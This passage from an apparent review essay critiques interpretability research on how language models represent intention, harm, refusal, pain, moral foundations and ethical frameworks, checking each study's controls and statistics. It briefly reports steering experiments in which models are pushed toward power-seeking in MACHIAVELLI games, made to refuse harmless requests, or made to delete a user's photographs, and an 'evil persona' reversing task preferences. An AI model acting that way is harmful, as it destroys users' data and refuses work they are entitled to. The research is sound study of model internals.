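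The patch used by Raimondi and colleagues removes much more than one layer's contribution, although they describe it as a surgical intervention and the bias as localised in specific layers. It inserts a state from a pretrained model that has processed the prompt from the start, so patching after layer 11 cancels the effects of fine-tuning in the first 11 layers. This in effect creates a hybrid model, with pretrained layers at the bottom and fine-tuned layers on top.

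This also weakens the claim about middle and late layers. The researchers measured the patch's side effects at layer 11 for Llama, 15 for Mistral and 19 for Gemma, partly because the remaining gap was small there. Llama has 32 layers, so the upper two-thirds of the patched model were still fine-tuned. If those layers contained the bias on their own, the gap should have remained. Either those layers depend on what fine-tuning changed in earlier layers, or they don't work properly with states from the pretrained model.

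A gap of zero is also easy to produce by accident, since a model that gives every scenario a 5 or picks numbers at random has no Knobe effect. Choosing the best of several dozen layers makes such a result more likely. The scenarios with obvious answers would help here too, because a patch that removes only the moral asymmetry should preserve the difference between the model's ratings of a murder and an accident.

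The patch did not cause a general breakdown. The patched models performed about as well as the fine-tuned ones on four general benchmarks, with an average loss of 1.1 percentage points for Llama, 0.2 for Mistral and 1.5 for Gemma. But some individual scores changed more. Mistral's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell from 55.9% to 46.1%, while its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose from 53.4% to 59.3%. Both moved most of the way back to the pretrained model's scores. The patch seems to undo much of the fine-tuning, not just the Knobe effect.

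The ratings show that the fine-tuned models' judgments of intention depend on whether the side effect is good or bad. In Malle and colleagues' account, people judge intention first and blame afterwards. *Blaming Mindreaders* describes a competing "blame-first" view, in which people's judgments of moral responsibility come first and influence whether they call the action intentional. The Knobe effect fits the blame-first view more naturally, though a language model could also produce it because "intentionally" appears more often with words for harm than with words for help.

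The dependence matters for Yu and colleagues' probes, which they trained only on stories with bad outcomes. Under their narrower definition of intention, Bill releases the gadget just as deliberately whether it kills babies or cures them, so a probe for intention in this sense should score both versions the same. If it scores the harmful version higher, the intention direction also encodes how bad the outcome is, and steering along it changes both.

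## Representations of harm and moral valence

If a probe for intention also responds to how bad the outcome was, it detects something besides intention, though it is less clear what. Researchers have found directions in hidden states that they call harm, immorality, utility or pain, usually by comparing unpleasant texts with pleasant or neutral ones. Such a direction may track a bad event, a wrongful act, a request that the model should refuse, or just words with negative connotations.

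A bad outcome, a wrong act, a refusal and violent wording can each occur without the others. "The five hikers never came home" reports a bad event in which nobody did anything wrong. A guard who loosens a stranger's safety rope acts wrongly even if the stranger notices in time to avoid harm. A chatbot has to decline a request for next week's lottery numbers, although the request is harmless. Someone who asks how to kill the lights in her room uses a violent verb in a harmless request.

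In most collections of harmful text, harm, blame, violent language and grounds for refusal occur together. A stabbing, for example, has a victim, a culprit and a violent verb, and a model should refuse to help with one. The name that researchers give a direction therefore matters less than the texts they compared to find it. A model that scores outcomes needs to encode only bad events, one that evaluates acts must also connect the harm to what somebody did, and one that matches text needs only the words.

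### Early directions for utility, morality and harm

In 2023, Zou and colleagues gave Llama-2-13B-Chat pairs of scenarios, one more desirable than the other, and extracted a direction they called utility. The more desirable scenario need not involve better conduct, so the comparison is between good and bad events, and it does not control for wording.

They computed the direction in several ways. Logistic regression classified new scenarios most accurately, but strengthening or weakening its direction hardly changed what the model wrote. The difference of means did best overall across classification, steering and removal. In the steering test, the model continued 250 half-finished scenarios, and a separate sentiment classifier checked whether the continuations had become more positive. This test can't distinguish a direction for people's welfare from a direction for cheerful words.

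For morality, the researchers used descriptions of right and wrong behaviour, which are closer to what a verdict on an act requires. But when they monitored another model's output for immorality, their indicator rose when the output raised threatening children with a gun as an option, and also when the words "use the gun" appeared in harmless text. They suggest that the phrase is strongly associated with immoral behaviour. They derived their direction for harmfulness from 64 harmful instructions in one data set and 64 ordinary requests in another. It classified over 90% of new instructions correctly, but the two sets differ in topic, vocabulary and whether a model would normally refuse, and any of these differences could explain the accuracy.

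Zou and colleagues also changed how models played the text games of the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which scores an agent's unethical and power-seeking behaviour as well as its success. They trained small additional weight matrices to shift the hidden states toward or away from immorality and power-seeking. The table shows averages over 30 games.

| Model and score | Shifted toward immorality and power | Unmodified | Shifted away |
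|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, immorality | 110.0 | 100.2 | 93.5 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, game reward | 16.8 | 19.5 | 19.4 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat, immorality | 97.6 | 96.6 | 92.4 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat, game reward | 17.6 | 17.7 | 18.8 |

The immorality score moved in the intended direction in both models, although shifting the larger one toward immorality raised its score by only one point. Shifting away from immorality barely reduced reward. The researchers derived the shift by running ordinary instructions with contrasting prompts, rather than by comparing harmful acts with harmless ones. The agents may therefore have behaved better because they were playing a better-behaved character, without evaluating the harm in each option any differently.

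### Separating harmfulness from refusal

Because chat models learn to refuse harmful requests, a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests could encode either the harm or the model's upcoming refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated the two in Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct.

Chat models wrap each request in a fixed template, so a few more tokens follow the user's last word. Zhao and colleagues recorded the hidden state at the last token of the request and at the last token of the template. At each position, they averaged the states separately for harmful requests that the model refused and harmless requests that it accepted. These two groups differ in both harm and refusal, so the informative cases are harmless requests that the model refused and harmful requests that it accepted.

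At the end of the request, the states for those cases were mostly closer to the average that matched their harmfulness, but at the end of the template they were closer to the average that matched the model's response. The refused harmless requests are also evidence against a simple keyword explanation, because they came from a test set of innocent requests that sound dangerous. If the state at the end of the request had encoded only alarming words, it should have been closer to the harmful average for those requests.

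The researchers then computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction at the end of the template. Adding either one could make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, the refusal rate rose to 94% with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction. The refusal rate alone is therefore weak evidence of what a direction encodes. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles.

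To distinguish the effects, Zhao and colleagues described what a user wanted to do and changed the question to "Could this user prompt cause harm?" They told the model to answer "Certainly" if the prompt could cause harm and "No" otherwise. For a harmless request, such as one to kill the lights, increasing perceived harm should now produce "Certainly", while a stronger tendency to refuse should keep the answer at "No".

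Adding the harmfulness direction switched answers about harmless requests to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. A push toward negative words could explain the refusal direction's effects in both tasks, but not why the harmfulness direction led to refusals in the first task and "Certainly" in the second. The evidence is weaker because these last two effects are clearest in different models. The main figures for the changed question come from Qwen2, where the harmfulness direction had caused far fewer refusals than the refusal direction.

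The test separates harmfulness from refusal, but not bad events from wrongful acts. A request for help with a burglary describes both a wrongful plan and a likely victim, and the question about causing harm applies to both. Asking the model about natural disasters and failed crimes would help separate the two.

In research on moral dilemmas, it matters which token the hidden state is taken from. A researcher who compares harmful with harmless requests at the last token of the prompt may find a refusal direction and label it harm. Steering along that direction would then change how willing the model is to answer, and refusals are easy to mistake for deontological verdicts.

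### Directions for moral foundations

Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions differ between kinds of risk, while refusal directions are much alike. In psychology, *moral foundations theory* similarly holds that people judge conduct by several partly separate concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, in some versions, liberty. A rival theory reduces all moral judgment to perceived harm.

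In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for the five moral foundations in 14 Llama, Qwen and Mistral models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They collected about 200 short scenarios per foundation, most written by GPT-5-mini, and about 200 more in the same format where someone violates only a social convention. They computed a direction for each foundation by subtracting the average hidden state for the convention scenarios from the average for that foundation's scenarios.

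This is a better control than a neutral sentence because both sets describe a person violating a norm, so the directions should not merely encode that someone did something unusual. They may still encode topics, since stories about loyalty tend to involve families, teams and countries. In stories about care, the wrongful act usually comes with suffering, so the care direction may track either the act or the suffering.

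The researchers tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. In all 35 combinations of seven pretrained models and five foundations, posts about the foundation scored higher on average than comparison posts. The differences were modest, although Yu, Yi and colleagues describe the foundations as "highly separable". Even at the best layer, the standardised distance between the two sets of scores ranged from 0.16 to 0.71. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a distance of 0.71 means a relevant post outscores a comparison post about 69% of the time, and 0.16 means about 55%, compared with 50% for guessing.

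They also take the separate directions as support for moral pluralism over the theory that morality reduces to harm. This doesn't follow, because a model that judged all conduct by harm alone would also have separate directions. It would still need to encode whether a story is about a soldier or a patient in order to continue the story.

Steering provided evidence that the directions affect answers. Yu, Yi and colleagues added each direction at the last token while the model answered a questionnaire on the moral foundations. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score for the targeted foundation rose nearly in proportion to how much of the direction they added, and fell when they subtracted it. They had chosen the layer for each model by how orderly this response was, which favours a good fit.

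Fine-tuning strengthened the effect in some models and weakened it in others. The slope rose from 0.41 to 1.42 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.13 to 2.62 in Mistral-7B, whereas the Qwen chat models responded only a quarter to half as strongly as their pretrained versions. Adding the ten best-matching sparse autoencoder features worked at least as well as adding the full direction in 17 of 20 cases.

A higher score on care items is evidence of a specific effect on care only if the other scores rise less, because a push toward agreement would raise them all. The headline slopes measure how steering along each direction changes the score for that direction's own foundation. The steering also shifted ratings on a general values questionnaire and a question about political ideology, which the researchers interpret as a link between related concepts, consistent with findings in people. None of these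 instruments measures verdicts on particular acts, so a model could agree more strongly with care items and still judge the footbridge case as before.

### Moral words in English and Chinese

If a moral direction works in more than one language, it can't depend entirely on particular words. In *The Straight and Narrow*, Hu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of sentences in English and in Chinese. The sentences in each pair open the same way, but one ends with a virtue and the other with a vice. At an animal shelter, for example, the narrator expresses "compassion" by volunteering or "apathy" by ignoring the animals. In Llama 3.1, a probe sorted the sentences into ten classes, a virtue and a vice for each of five moral foundations, with 65.6% accuracy at the best layer.

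The endings contain keywords from published dictionaries of moral terms. A program that looked up those keywords could sort most of the sentences without a language model, so the accuracy is weak evidence that the hidden states encode more than the positive or negative connotations of words. Transfer between languages is a more useful test, and the results were uneven. For care, probes trained on Chinese and tested on English scored about 28 percentage points higher than the reverse. For the virtue side of sanctity, probes trained on English transferred better, by about 30 points. For unfairness, transfer was poor in both directions.

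Hu and colleagues attribute the asymmetries to culture. They suggest, for example, that the Chinese representation of care includes the Confucian ideal of benevolence, which is broader than avoiding harm. But the asymmetries could also come from how the probes classify sentences, which depends on both a direction and a cut-off. If all Chinese sentences have somewhat different hidden states from English ones, the cut-off may be wrong even where the direction is right. The probe would then classify too many sentences as positive, or too many as negative, in one language only. Measuring AUROC, which doesn't depend on a cut-off, would show whether the asymmetries remain.

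The steering vectors are the difference between the average states for virtue and vice, and one check is whether the earlier probes detect the added vector. This check is close to circular because the probes were trained to detect the same difference using the same kind of sentences.

### A shared moral component

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, asked how the foundation directions relate to each other in three pretrained OLMo models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. For each of six foundations, he trained a probe on 32 moral sentences and 32 neutral ones matched for length, grammar and topic. Matching for topic addresses one worry about the foundation directions of Yu, Yi and colleagues, but a neutral sentence is a weaker control than a sentence about a violated convention.

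The average cosine similarity between the six directions was 0.26. For a set of non-moral concepts treated in the same way, it was 0.013. If each moral direction is the sum of one component that all of them share and another that is unique to it and at right angles to everything else, then

$$w_i = a\,s + \sqrt{1 - a^2}\;u_i, \qquad \cos(w_i, w_j) = a^2$$

where $s$ is the shared component, $u_i$ the unique one, and all vectors have length 1. With a cosine of 0.26, $a$ is about 0.51, so the shared component makes up roughly a quarter of each direction's squared length. Each probe also had 2,049 parameters or more and only 64 training sentences. The resulting noise differs between probes and pushes the cosines toward zero, so the true overlap may be larger.

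Reblitz-Richardson interprets the shared component as specifically moral but acknowledges that it might be emotional charge in general. His comparison can't distinguish between the two because the moral sentences, unlike their neutral partners, are about something that matters to people, and the non-moral concepts need not have that in common. A set of sentences about bad luck, illness and bereavement would test whether the component represents wrongdoing or bad events in general.

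He found no sign that the six directions fall into the two groups the theory predicts, with care, fairness and liberty in one and loyalty, authority and sanctity in the other. But there are only ten ways to split six items into two groups of three, so his test could not have produced a *p*-value below 0.10.

Reblitz-Richardson also trained probes on 300 short dilemmas that each set two foundations against each other. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours of agony. The probes distinguished dilemmas from matched neutral sentences with 94.2% accuracy. A dilemma's direction overlapped 2.7 times as much with the directions for its own two foundations as with those for a mismatched pair, but most of it overlapped with neither of its own.

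He concludes that the model represents "moral tension itself, not a pre-resolved judgment". The part outside the two foundations could be tension, noise from small training sets, or anything else that distinguishes these stories from neutral sentences. One could isolate tension by comparing the nurse's case with a version in which the painkiller is approved, so that care and authority are both present and agree. The cosines also don't show whether the model uses any of these directions to reach a verdict.

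### Weak moral distinctions in 23 models

*Mechanistic Origin of Moral Indifference in Language Models* (Li, Teng and Wang, 2026) reaches a nearly opposite conclusion. It reports that the hidden states of 23 open models, ranging from 0.6 to 235 billion parameters, do not preserve the distinction between opposed categories such as care and harm, or between more and less typical cases within a category. Neither larger size nor safety training made a clear difference.

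The researchers used everyday actions with crowdsourced moral judgments. They inserted each action into a sentence that breaks off after "is morally", averaged the hidden states over its tokens, and subtracted the average over all actions. They then compared the average states for the clearest examples of care and of harm, and interpreted a high cosine similarity between them as a failure to distinguish care from harm. They also tested whether the states form clusters that match the moral categories, and whether a linear model can predict ten graded moral scores from them.

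Good probe results and high similarity between opposites are compatible. Actions that help and actions that hurt involve much the same people and situations, so suppose that the two averages share a topic component $t$ and differ only in a valence component $v$ at right angles to it:

$$\cos(t+v,\; t-v) = \frac{\lVert t\rVert^2 - \lVert v\rVert^2}{\lVert t\rVert^2 + \lVert v\rVert^2}$$

If $t$ is twice as long as $v$, the two averages have a cosine of 0.6, so the model can seem to treat care and harm alike even when it represents the difference. Subtracting one average from the other removes the topic and leaves $2v$, and a probe along that direction can separate care from harm perfectly if individual actions vary little along it. Clustering can also miss the difference, because it follows whatever varies most, which in everyday stories is probably the setting. A later layer can read a small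 component as easily as a probe can, so the similarity of two averages is weak evidence of what the model can use.

The linear prediction test is harder to explain in this way, because a linear model could find $v$. But that model must predict a graded score rather than a yes-or-no label. Li and colleagues calculated the score by multiplying how bad an annotator found an action by how widely that annotator expected others to agree. An action therefore scores 0.5 if the annotator found it very bad but expected half of people to agree, or if they found it moderately bad and expected everyone to agree. Each score came from a single annotator, so part of it reflects personal opinion that no hidden state could predict.

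The studies also test different distinctions. Reblitz-Richardson's probes separate moral from neutral sentences, and the directions of Yu, Yi and colleagues separate moral violations from broken conventions. Li and colleagues test whether a model distinguishes good conduct from bad within one moral foundation, which neither of those comparisons requires. The modest separation on Reddit posts suggests that the two camps' measurements differ less than their main claims do.

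Li and colleagues also adjusted the moral features of a sparse autoencoder for Qwen3-8B to match the human scores, and added the result to the model's hidden states. An AI judge preferred the modified model's answers to the original's in up to 75.4% of comparisons on a safety benchmark. Attributing this to better moral distinctions would require the same comparison with the unadjusted autoencoder.

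### Whose pain a direction encodes

To evaluate a harmful act, a model has to represent the harm as happening to someone in particular. Work on pain offers a test of this, with more careful controls than most work on harm. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) compared sentences about physical, psychological, social, moral and cognitive pain with control sentences about negative emotions (fear, anger and disgust), things going badly in the world, painless bodily sensations and neutral facts. The sentences about things going badly should control for bad events as such, and those about fear and anger should control for much of the general unpleasantness.

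In all 25 models tested, both pretrained and fine-tuned, the resulting direction separated pain from the controls, with an AUROC of 0.91 to 1.00 on sentences not used to fit it. Descriptions of injuries stated to be painless scored well below descriptions of pain but above the other controls, so the direction also responds slightly to injury.

Individual words carry some of this information. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeated the analysis with static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector regardless of context. A direction built from these vectors separated new pain sentences from everyday statements with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.88. It also placed painless injuries below pain, much as the language models had, which makes that control less convincing. But it was weak at separating pain from intense positive experiences (0.66 to 0.71), whereas the models'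 directions separated them in every case. The models therefore encode more than which words typically appear near painful ones.

Tagliabue and colleagues report that the direction responds to harm aimed at the model and not to suffering that a user describes. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) examines this claim in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B. It first compares sentences about the narrator's own pain with the same sentences in the third person. The directions built from the two sets had a cosine similarity of 0.63 to 0.73, so they share most of their content. But first-person pain scored about twice as high as third-person pain, relative to control sentences in the same grammatical person. In Llama, the differences from the controls were 6.0 for first-person pain and 2.9 for third-person pain.

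The pronoun alone explains little of this difference. The score distinguished first-person from third-person sentences with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.86 when they described pain, but only 0.58 to 0.63 when they were controls. If the direction tracked only the topic of pain, its scores would not depend on who feels the pain.

Ferrara then varied the target of 20 insults and threats. In one version the user directed them at the assistant, in another a coworker was about to hear them, and in the third the user's partner directed them at the user. Which target scored highest depended on the layer. Harm to the assistant scored clearly higher than both alternatives in 15 of 64 layers of Qwen2.5-32B, mostly between layers 8 and 19, but in only 3 of 32 layers of Llama. In the late layers, harm to other people usually scored higher. The claim by Tagliabue and colleagues therefore holds only at some layers,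 at least for these 20 sentences.

The victim in a moral dilemma is usually a third person, so a direction built from first-person pain could understate the harm. The direction also doesn't record who caused the harm. Ferrara varies who suffers but doesn't test whether the direction distinguishes an insult from an equally painful accident.

Steering with a harm direction might also worsen a model's answer to a moral dilemma for reasons unrelated to how it represents the victim. When Ferrara added the pain direction to Llama at about the strength used in the original study, 9 of 10 short completions contained words such as "guilty" or "worthless", and none mentioned physical pain. He also gave Qwen2.5-32B a choice between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp. It deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials with the pain direction and in 16% to 29% with a sadness direction.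 If adding the pain direction made the model represent the options as more harmful, it should have preferred the lamp. The direction seems instead to change the state or character from which the model writes, even though researchers derived it from descriptions of pain.

### A direction for what the model prefers

All the directions so far come from labels that researchers gave to texts. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, instead used the models' own choices. They repeatedly offered Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B pairs of tasks, recorded which one the model carried out, and computed a utility for each of 6,000 tasks from these choices. They then trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the end of the task description to predict the utility, and they call the probe's weights a preference vector.

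The probe's predictions correlated with the measured utilities of new tasks at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. For topics left out of the probe's training, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.87. In both models, the probe did better than one trained on the output of a separate text encoder, so the content of a task doesn't fully explain the result.

The more interesting test keeps the tasks the same and changes how the model evaluates them. Gilg and colleagues paired 500 harmful tasks with harmless ones on the same topics and had the model process a response that fulfilled each request. Gemma's preference score was 4.52 lower for the harmful tasks than for the harmless ones by default, but 1.15 higher under a prompt that gave the model an evil persona. The text encoder's score was lower for the harmful tasks in both cases, by 3.23 by default and 1.01 with the evil persona. A direction that represented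 violent words or bad events should not change sign when the words and events stay the same. The evil persona prompt adds text of its own, but another persona prompt without the evil content did not cause the reversal.

Steering supports the same reading in Gemma. The researchers added the vector at the tokens of one task and subtracted it at the tokens of the other. At 6% of the usual hidden-state size, the model chose the first task about 99% of the time, and when they reversed the signs, it chose that task about 1% of the time. A random direction of the same size had no effect. A general lean toward "yes" can't explain the switch, because the steering favoured one task and disfavoured the other.

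The vector also predicted and steered the choices of personas it wasn't trained on. An earlier ICML 2026 abstract of *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* calls the representation "largely shared across personas". The later version claims only that some preference information transfers, which fits the results better. For the evil persona, the correlation between predicted and actual utilities was 0.24. The probe did not transfer at all between Qwen's default assistant and a version fine-tuned to be sadistic. The same steering method also did not control Qwen's choices.

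A preference is broader than a moral judgment. The model may avoid one task because it is cruel and another because it is tedious, and both reasons lower the same score. For harmful tasks, a low preference also accompanies a readiness to refuse, and the evil persona reverses both. Still, the experiment isolates an evaluation that can change while the described harm stays fixed.

The choices here are also about what the model itself will do next, whereas a moral verdict is often about what somebody else did. One could give the model the same judging task for descriptions of the guard who pushes a stranger and the guard who lets him fall, and see whether the preference score at the description differs between them. If it does, steering the score there should change the verdict on the guard without changing how willing the model is to answer.

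## Directions for rules and for consequences

A preference score combines everything that counts for and against an option into one number, so a model could reach the same score for different reasons. A guard who refuses to push the stranger may be following a rule against killing, or may expect the push to do more harm than good. If a model represented judging by rules and judging by consequences separately, a researcher could strengthen one, weaken the other, and measure which one a verdict depends on.

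These two ways of judging correspond only loosely to act-based evaluation and outcome scoring. "First come, first served", for example, is a rule that has nothing to do with who causes or intends harm. Still, a model that computed every verdict from results would have little use for a separate representation of rules, except to understand people who talk about them.

### Probes for five ethical frameworks

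ETHICS, a benchmark of short moral scenarios, has separate sets for deontology, utilitarianism, virtue, justice and commonsense morality. *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* (Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan, 2026) trained a linear probe on each set for each of six models, with 4 to 72 billion parameters, to predict the correct answers from the model's hidden states. In Llama-3.3-70B, the virtue probe reached 95% accuracy and the utilitarianism probe 84%.

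The researchers then tested each probe on the other four sets. The probes transferred very unevenly. In Llama-3.3-70B, the deontology probe was right on 67% of the virtue scenarios, but the commonsense probe was right on only 51% of the justice scenarios, which is about chance. Xu and colleagues conclude that models don't reduce ethics to one dimension from bad to good, because if they did, every probe would detect that dimension and transfer about equally well.

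A model with a single dimension could also produce uneven transfer, because the labels in the five sets mean different things. In the utilitarianism set, the label records whether the more pleasant of two situations is option A or option B. In the virtue set, it records whether a behaviour reflects a trait, so a cruel act paired with the word "cruel" is labelled "yes". Neither label corresponds to good and bad, so a probe for goodness would fail on both sets.

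The commonsense probes' failure on the justice set is harder to explain this way, since the first set is about what is acceptable and the second about what is just. Another possible explanation is that a probe's cut-off may be in the wrong place for a new set. The probes stayed highly confident even where they failed, which would happen if nearly all the new hidden states lay far to one side of the cut-off.

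Xu and colleagues also tested whether disagreement between the deontology and utilitarianism probes goes with unstable answers. With $p_d$ and $p_u$ as the two probes' probabilities for the positive label, they defined

$$C = |p_d - p_u| \times \min(c_d, c_u), \qquad c = 2\,|p - 0.5|$$

The score is high only when the probes disagree and both are confident. Probabilities of 0.95 and 0.10 give 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68, while 0.95 and 0.50 give zero. The researchers sampled ten answers per scenario and measured how much the choices varied. The variation correlated with $C$ at 0.36 in Mistral-7B, 0.29 in Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.32 in Llama-3.3-70B.

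They interpret high scores as a conflict between ethical representations, but warn that hard scenarios may cause both the disagreement and the unstable answers. A utilitarianism probe learns from labels marking which of two situations is more pleasant, so it's also unclear what its output means for a scenario with only one situation.

After submitting the paper, the researchers ran more checks and reported them among its limitations. The probes' predictions for a scenario and for a paraphrase of it correlated only weakly, so the probes partly detect the benchmark's wording. Steering along the probe directions changed whether the model preferred option A or B, but did not make its ethical answers more accurate. All the prompts end by asking for (A) or (B), so a probe can succeed by detecting which letter the model is about to write, and steering along its direction would then change the letter.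 The study therefore shows that models' hidden states differ between the five sets, but not that a model has five ways of judging.

### Two ways of asking the same question

Asking the same kind of question throughout avoids the problem with the labels. Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, took scenarios from ETHICS and two other collections and asked whether an action was acceptable, either "given the social rule" that applies to it or "considering the outcomes and effects on those involved". The design crosses these two framings with the two correct answers, "acceptable" and "unacceptable", and each of the four combinations has 180 training examples.

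Shi trained one probe for the framing and one for the correct answer, using hidden states at the last prompt token in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. In all three models, the framing direction's scores correlated with the framing at 0.88 to 0.98 and hardly at all with the correct answer. The answer direction's scores correlated with the correct answer at 0.86 to 0.91, and the correlation between the two sets of scores was at most 0.032 in absolute value.

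This last figure is a correlation between scores, not the angle between the directions, so it does not establish Shi's claim that the directions are orthogonal. The design also keeps the correlation small. Both framings have equal numbers of acceptable and unacceptable cases, so the framing and acceptability labels are uncorrelated, and two probes that each follow their own label closely must give nearly uncorrelated scores. Given the other correlations in Qwen, this one could not have exceeded about 0.27. The result would be much the same if the framing direction encoded only the presence of the word "rule".

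Every benchmark question states its framing, so word counts alone are enough to identify it. Shi therefore wrote 32 new questions with different phrasings. On these, the probe was right 59.4% of the time, compared with 50.0% and 43.8% for two classifiers based on word counts, and 75.0% for a simple list of keywords. The probe's advantage over the stronger word-count classifier was 9.4 points, or three questions. Shi reports it as 15.6 points, which is the advantage over the weaker one. Random guessing would match or beat the probe's score of 19 out of 32 about 19% of the time.

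The probe also classified questions from each of four sources when that source was left out of its training. It scored between 90% and 100% on three of them, for which Shi reports an average of 96.7%. It scored 51.7% on the fourth, the deontology part of ETHICS. Both framings in that source open with the same excuse and differ only in how the question ends, so the wording gives the probe the least help there. That makes the low score more informative about the probe than the three high ones.

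Shi cautions that a model whose hidden states separate the two conditions "has distinguished two ways of being asked, not adopted a moral theory". This fairly describes the probing results, and the main question is what happens when the framing direction changes the verdict.

### A shift toward approval

Shi added the direction, scaled to about 14% of the hidden state's usual size, to Qwen's hidden state at the last token of the prompt and measured the log-odds of "acceptable" against "unacceptable". For rule-framed questions, the log-odds rose by 2.03 (Cohen's *d* = 1.03) where the correct answer was "acceptable" and by 2.88 (*d* = 1.66) where it was "unacceptable". Here, *d* is the average change divided by how much the change varies between questions. Values above 1 mean the effect is large and fairly consistent, but they don't show that it has anything to do with rules.

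For consequence-framed questions, the main results include only the effect of subtracting the direction, which lowered the log-odds by 0.64 and 1.38. So adding the direction made the model more approving of rule-framed cases, and subtracting it made the model less approving of consequence-framed ones, as would happen with a direction for general approval.

The missing figures can be partly recovered. Shi reports that adding the direction raised the log-odds by an average of 2.24 over all questions whose correct answer was "acceptable". If half of those questions were the rule-framed ones, with an average rise of 2.03, the average rise for the consequence-framed half must have been about 2.46. Shi also notes that the log-odds rose in all four groups, and suggests that training had taught the model to associate rules with permission.

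A separate comparison of layers 6 to 15 contradicts these numbers. Its layer 10 results come from the same model, direction and strength as the main results, but their signs differ.

| Question framing and correct answer | Main results | Layer comparison, direction added at layer 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule, acceptable | +2.03 (direction added) | −1.08 |
| Rule, unacceptable | +2.88 (direction added) | −0.08 |
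| Consequence, acceptable | −0.64 (direction subtracted) | +0.92 |
| Consequence, unacceptable | −1.38 (direction subtracted) | +1.21 |

The layer comparison would be much better evidence of an effect that depends on framing, because consequence-framed cases became more acceptable while rule-framed ones did not. But the paper doesn't explain why the same intervention raised the log-odds of rule-framed cases in one analysis and lowered them in another. A reversed sign can't explain it, because if "added" in the right-hand column meant "subtracted", the consequence-framed cases should have fallen there as they do in the main results. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, neither set of numbers is a safe basis for a claim about selectivity.

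Random directions had smaller effects. At two-thirds of the main strength, the framing direction moved the log-odds by 1.72 on average, while two random directions moved them by 0.78 and 0.64. Two random directions are a small sample, and the comparison shows only that the framing direction affects the verdict more than an arbitrary direction does, which would also be true of a direction for approval.

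Removing the directions had almost no selective effect, so either the verdicts don't depend on them or the model holds the same information elsewhere. Shi therefore claims only that the framing direction is sufficient to change verdicts. Shi also tested whether the direction reflects how the model reasons when the question suggests neither framing, and found a correlation of −0.056 with the model's reasoning style. The reported *p*-value of 0.79 implies only about 25 prompts, so the test could have missed a moderate correlation, but the result gives no evidence that the direction governs how the model reasons.

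Another argument for two independent representations is based on the order of the interventions. Shi steered with one direction at layer 5 and the other at layer 10, then swapped them. The order mattered less than it did for most pairs of random directions. But the difference was at the 8th percentile of 100 random pairs, so the *p*-value is about 0.08, not less than 0.0001 as reported.

### Ten conflict pairs

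Shi's main argument against a general shift toward approval comes from ten pairs of new questions in which the rule and the consequences support opposite answers. In one pair, a doctor has a single dose of a rare medication. A 70-year-old was first on the waiting list, and a 10-year-old has decades left to live. Both questions are about whether giving the dose to the 70-year-old is acceptable. The first includes the statement that the hospital must follow the first-come-first-served rule, and the second includes the statement that treating the child would save about 60 more years of life. Shi labels the correct answers "acceptable" and "unacceptable", respectively.

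Adding the framing direction raised Qwen's accuracy on the rule-framed questions from 4 of 10 to 7 of 10. None of its answers to the consequence-framed questions changed, so accuracy there stayed at 8 of 10. Shi argues that the effect must depend on the framing, because a general push toward approval would have changed answers in both groups.

But the log-odds of the consequence-framed questions did change, by +2.61 on average. A push toward approval changes a printed answer only when the question starts out close enough to the boundary. If the push adds $\delta$ to the log-odds $s$, then the answer flips from "unacceptable" to "acceptable" only if

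$$-\delta < s < 0$$

Suppose $\delta$ is 2.6 for every question. A rule-framed question at −1.5 moves to +1.1 and flips, while a consequence-framed question at −4.0 moves to −1.4 and doesn't. The model's approval has increased by the same amount for both. Shi mentions that the consequence-framed answers were too confident to flip. If so, the different starting points are enough to produce the uneven flips, which are then not evidence against a general increase in approval.

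If the other nine pairs are labeled like the one about the medication, "acceptable" is the right answer to the rule-framed questions and "unacceptable" to the consequence-framed ones. More approval could then correct mistakes only on the rule-framed questions, and on the others it could only cause them, so the three corrected rule-framed answers would not be evidence about rules. The sample is also small. If three flips fell at random among twenty questions, all three would be rule-framed about one time in ten.

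Cases in which a rule forbids an act but the consequences favour it could show whether a direction strengthens judgment by rule or general approval. Suppose a guard can save a stranger's life by lying to an attacker, and the question mentions a rule against lying. Strengthening judgment by rule should make the model rate the lie as less acceptable, whereas strengthening general approval should make it rate the lie as more acceptable. In the medication case, both would change the verdict in the same direction.

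### Scoring a vector against its competitor

Measuring how a direction changes a model's approval can't show whether the direction makes the model reason from rules or from results. In *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, Xu and Sun (2026) therefore scored the reasons a model gives. They compared Kantian deontology with act utilitarianism in Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3.5-9B. Weilun Xu is also the first author of the study of five frameworks.

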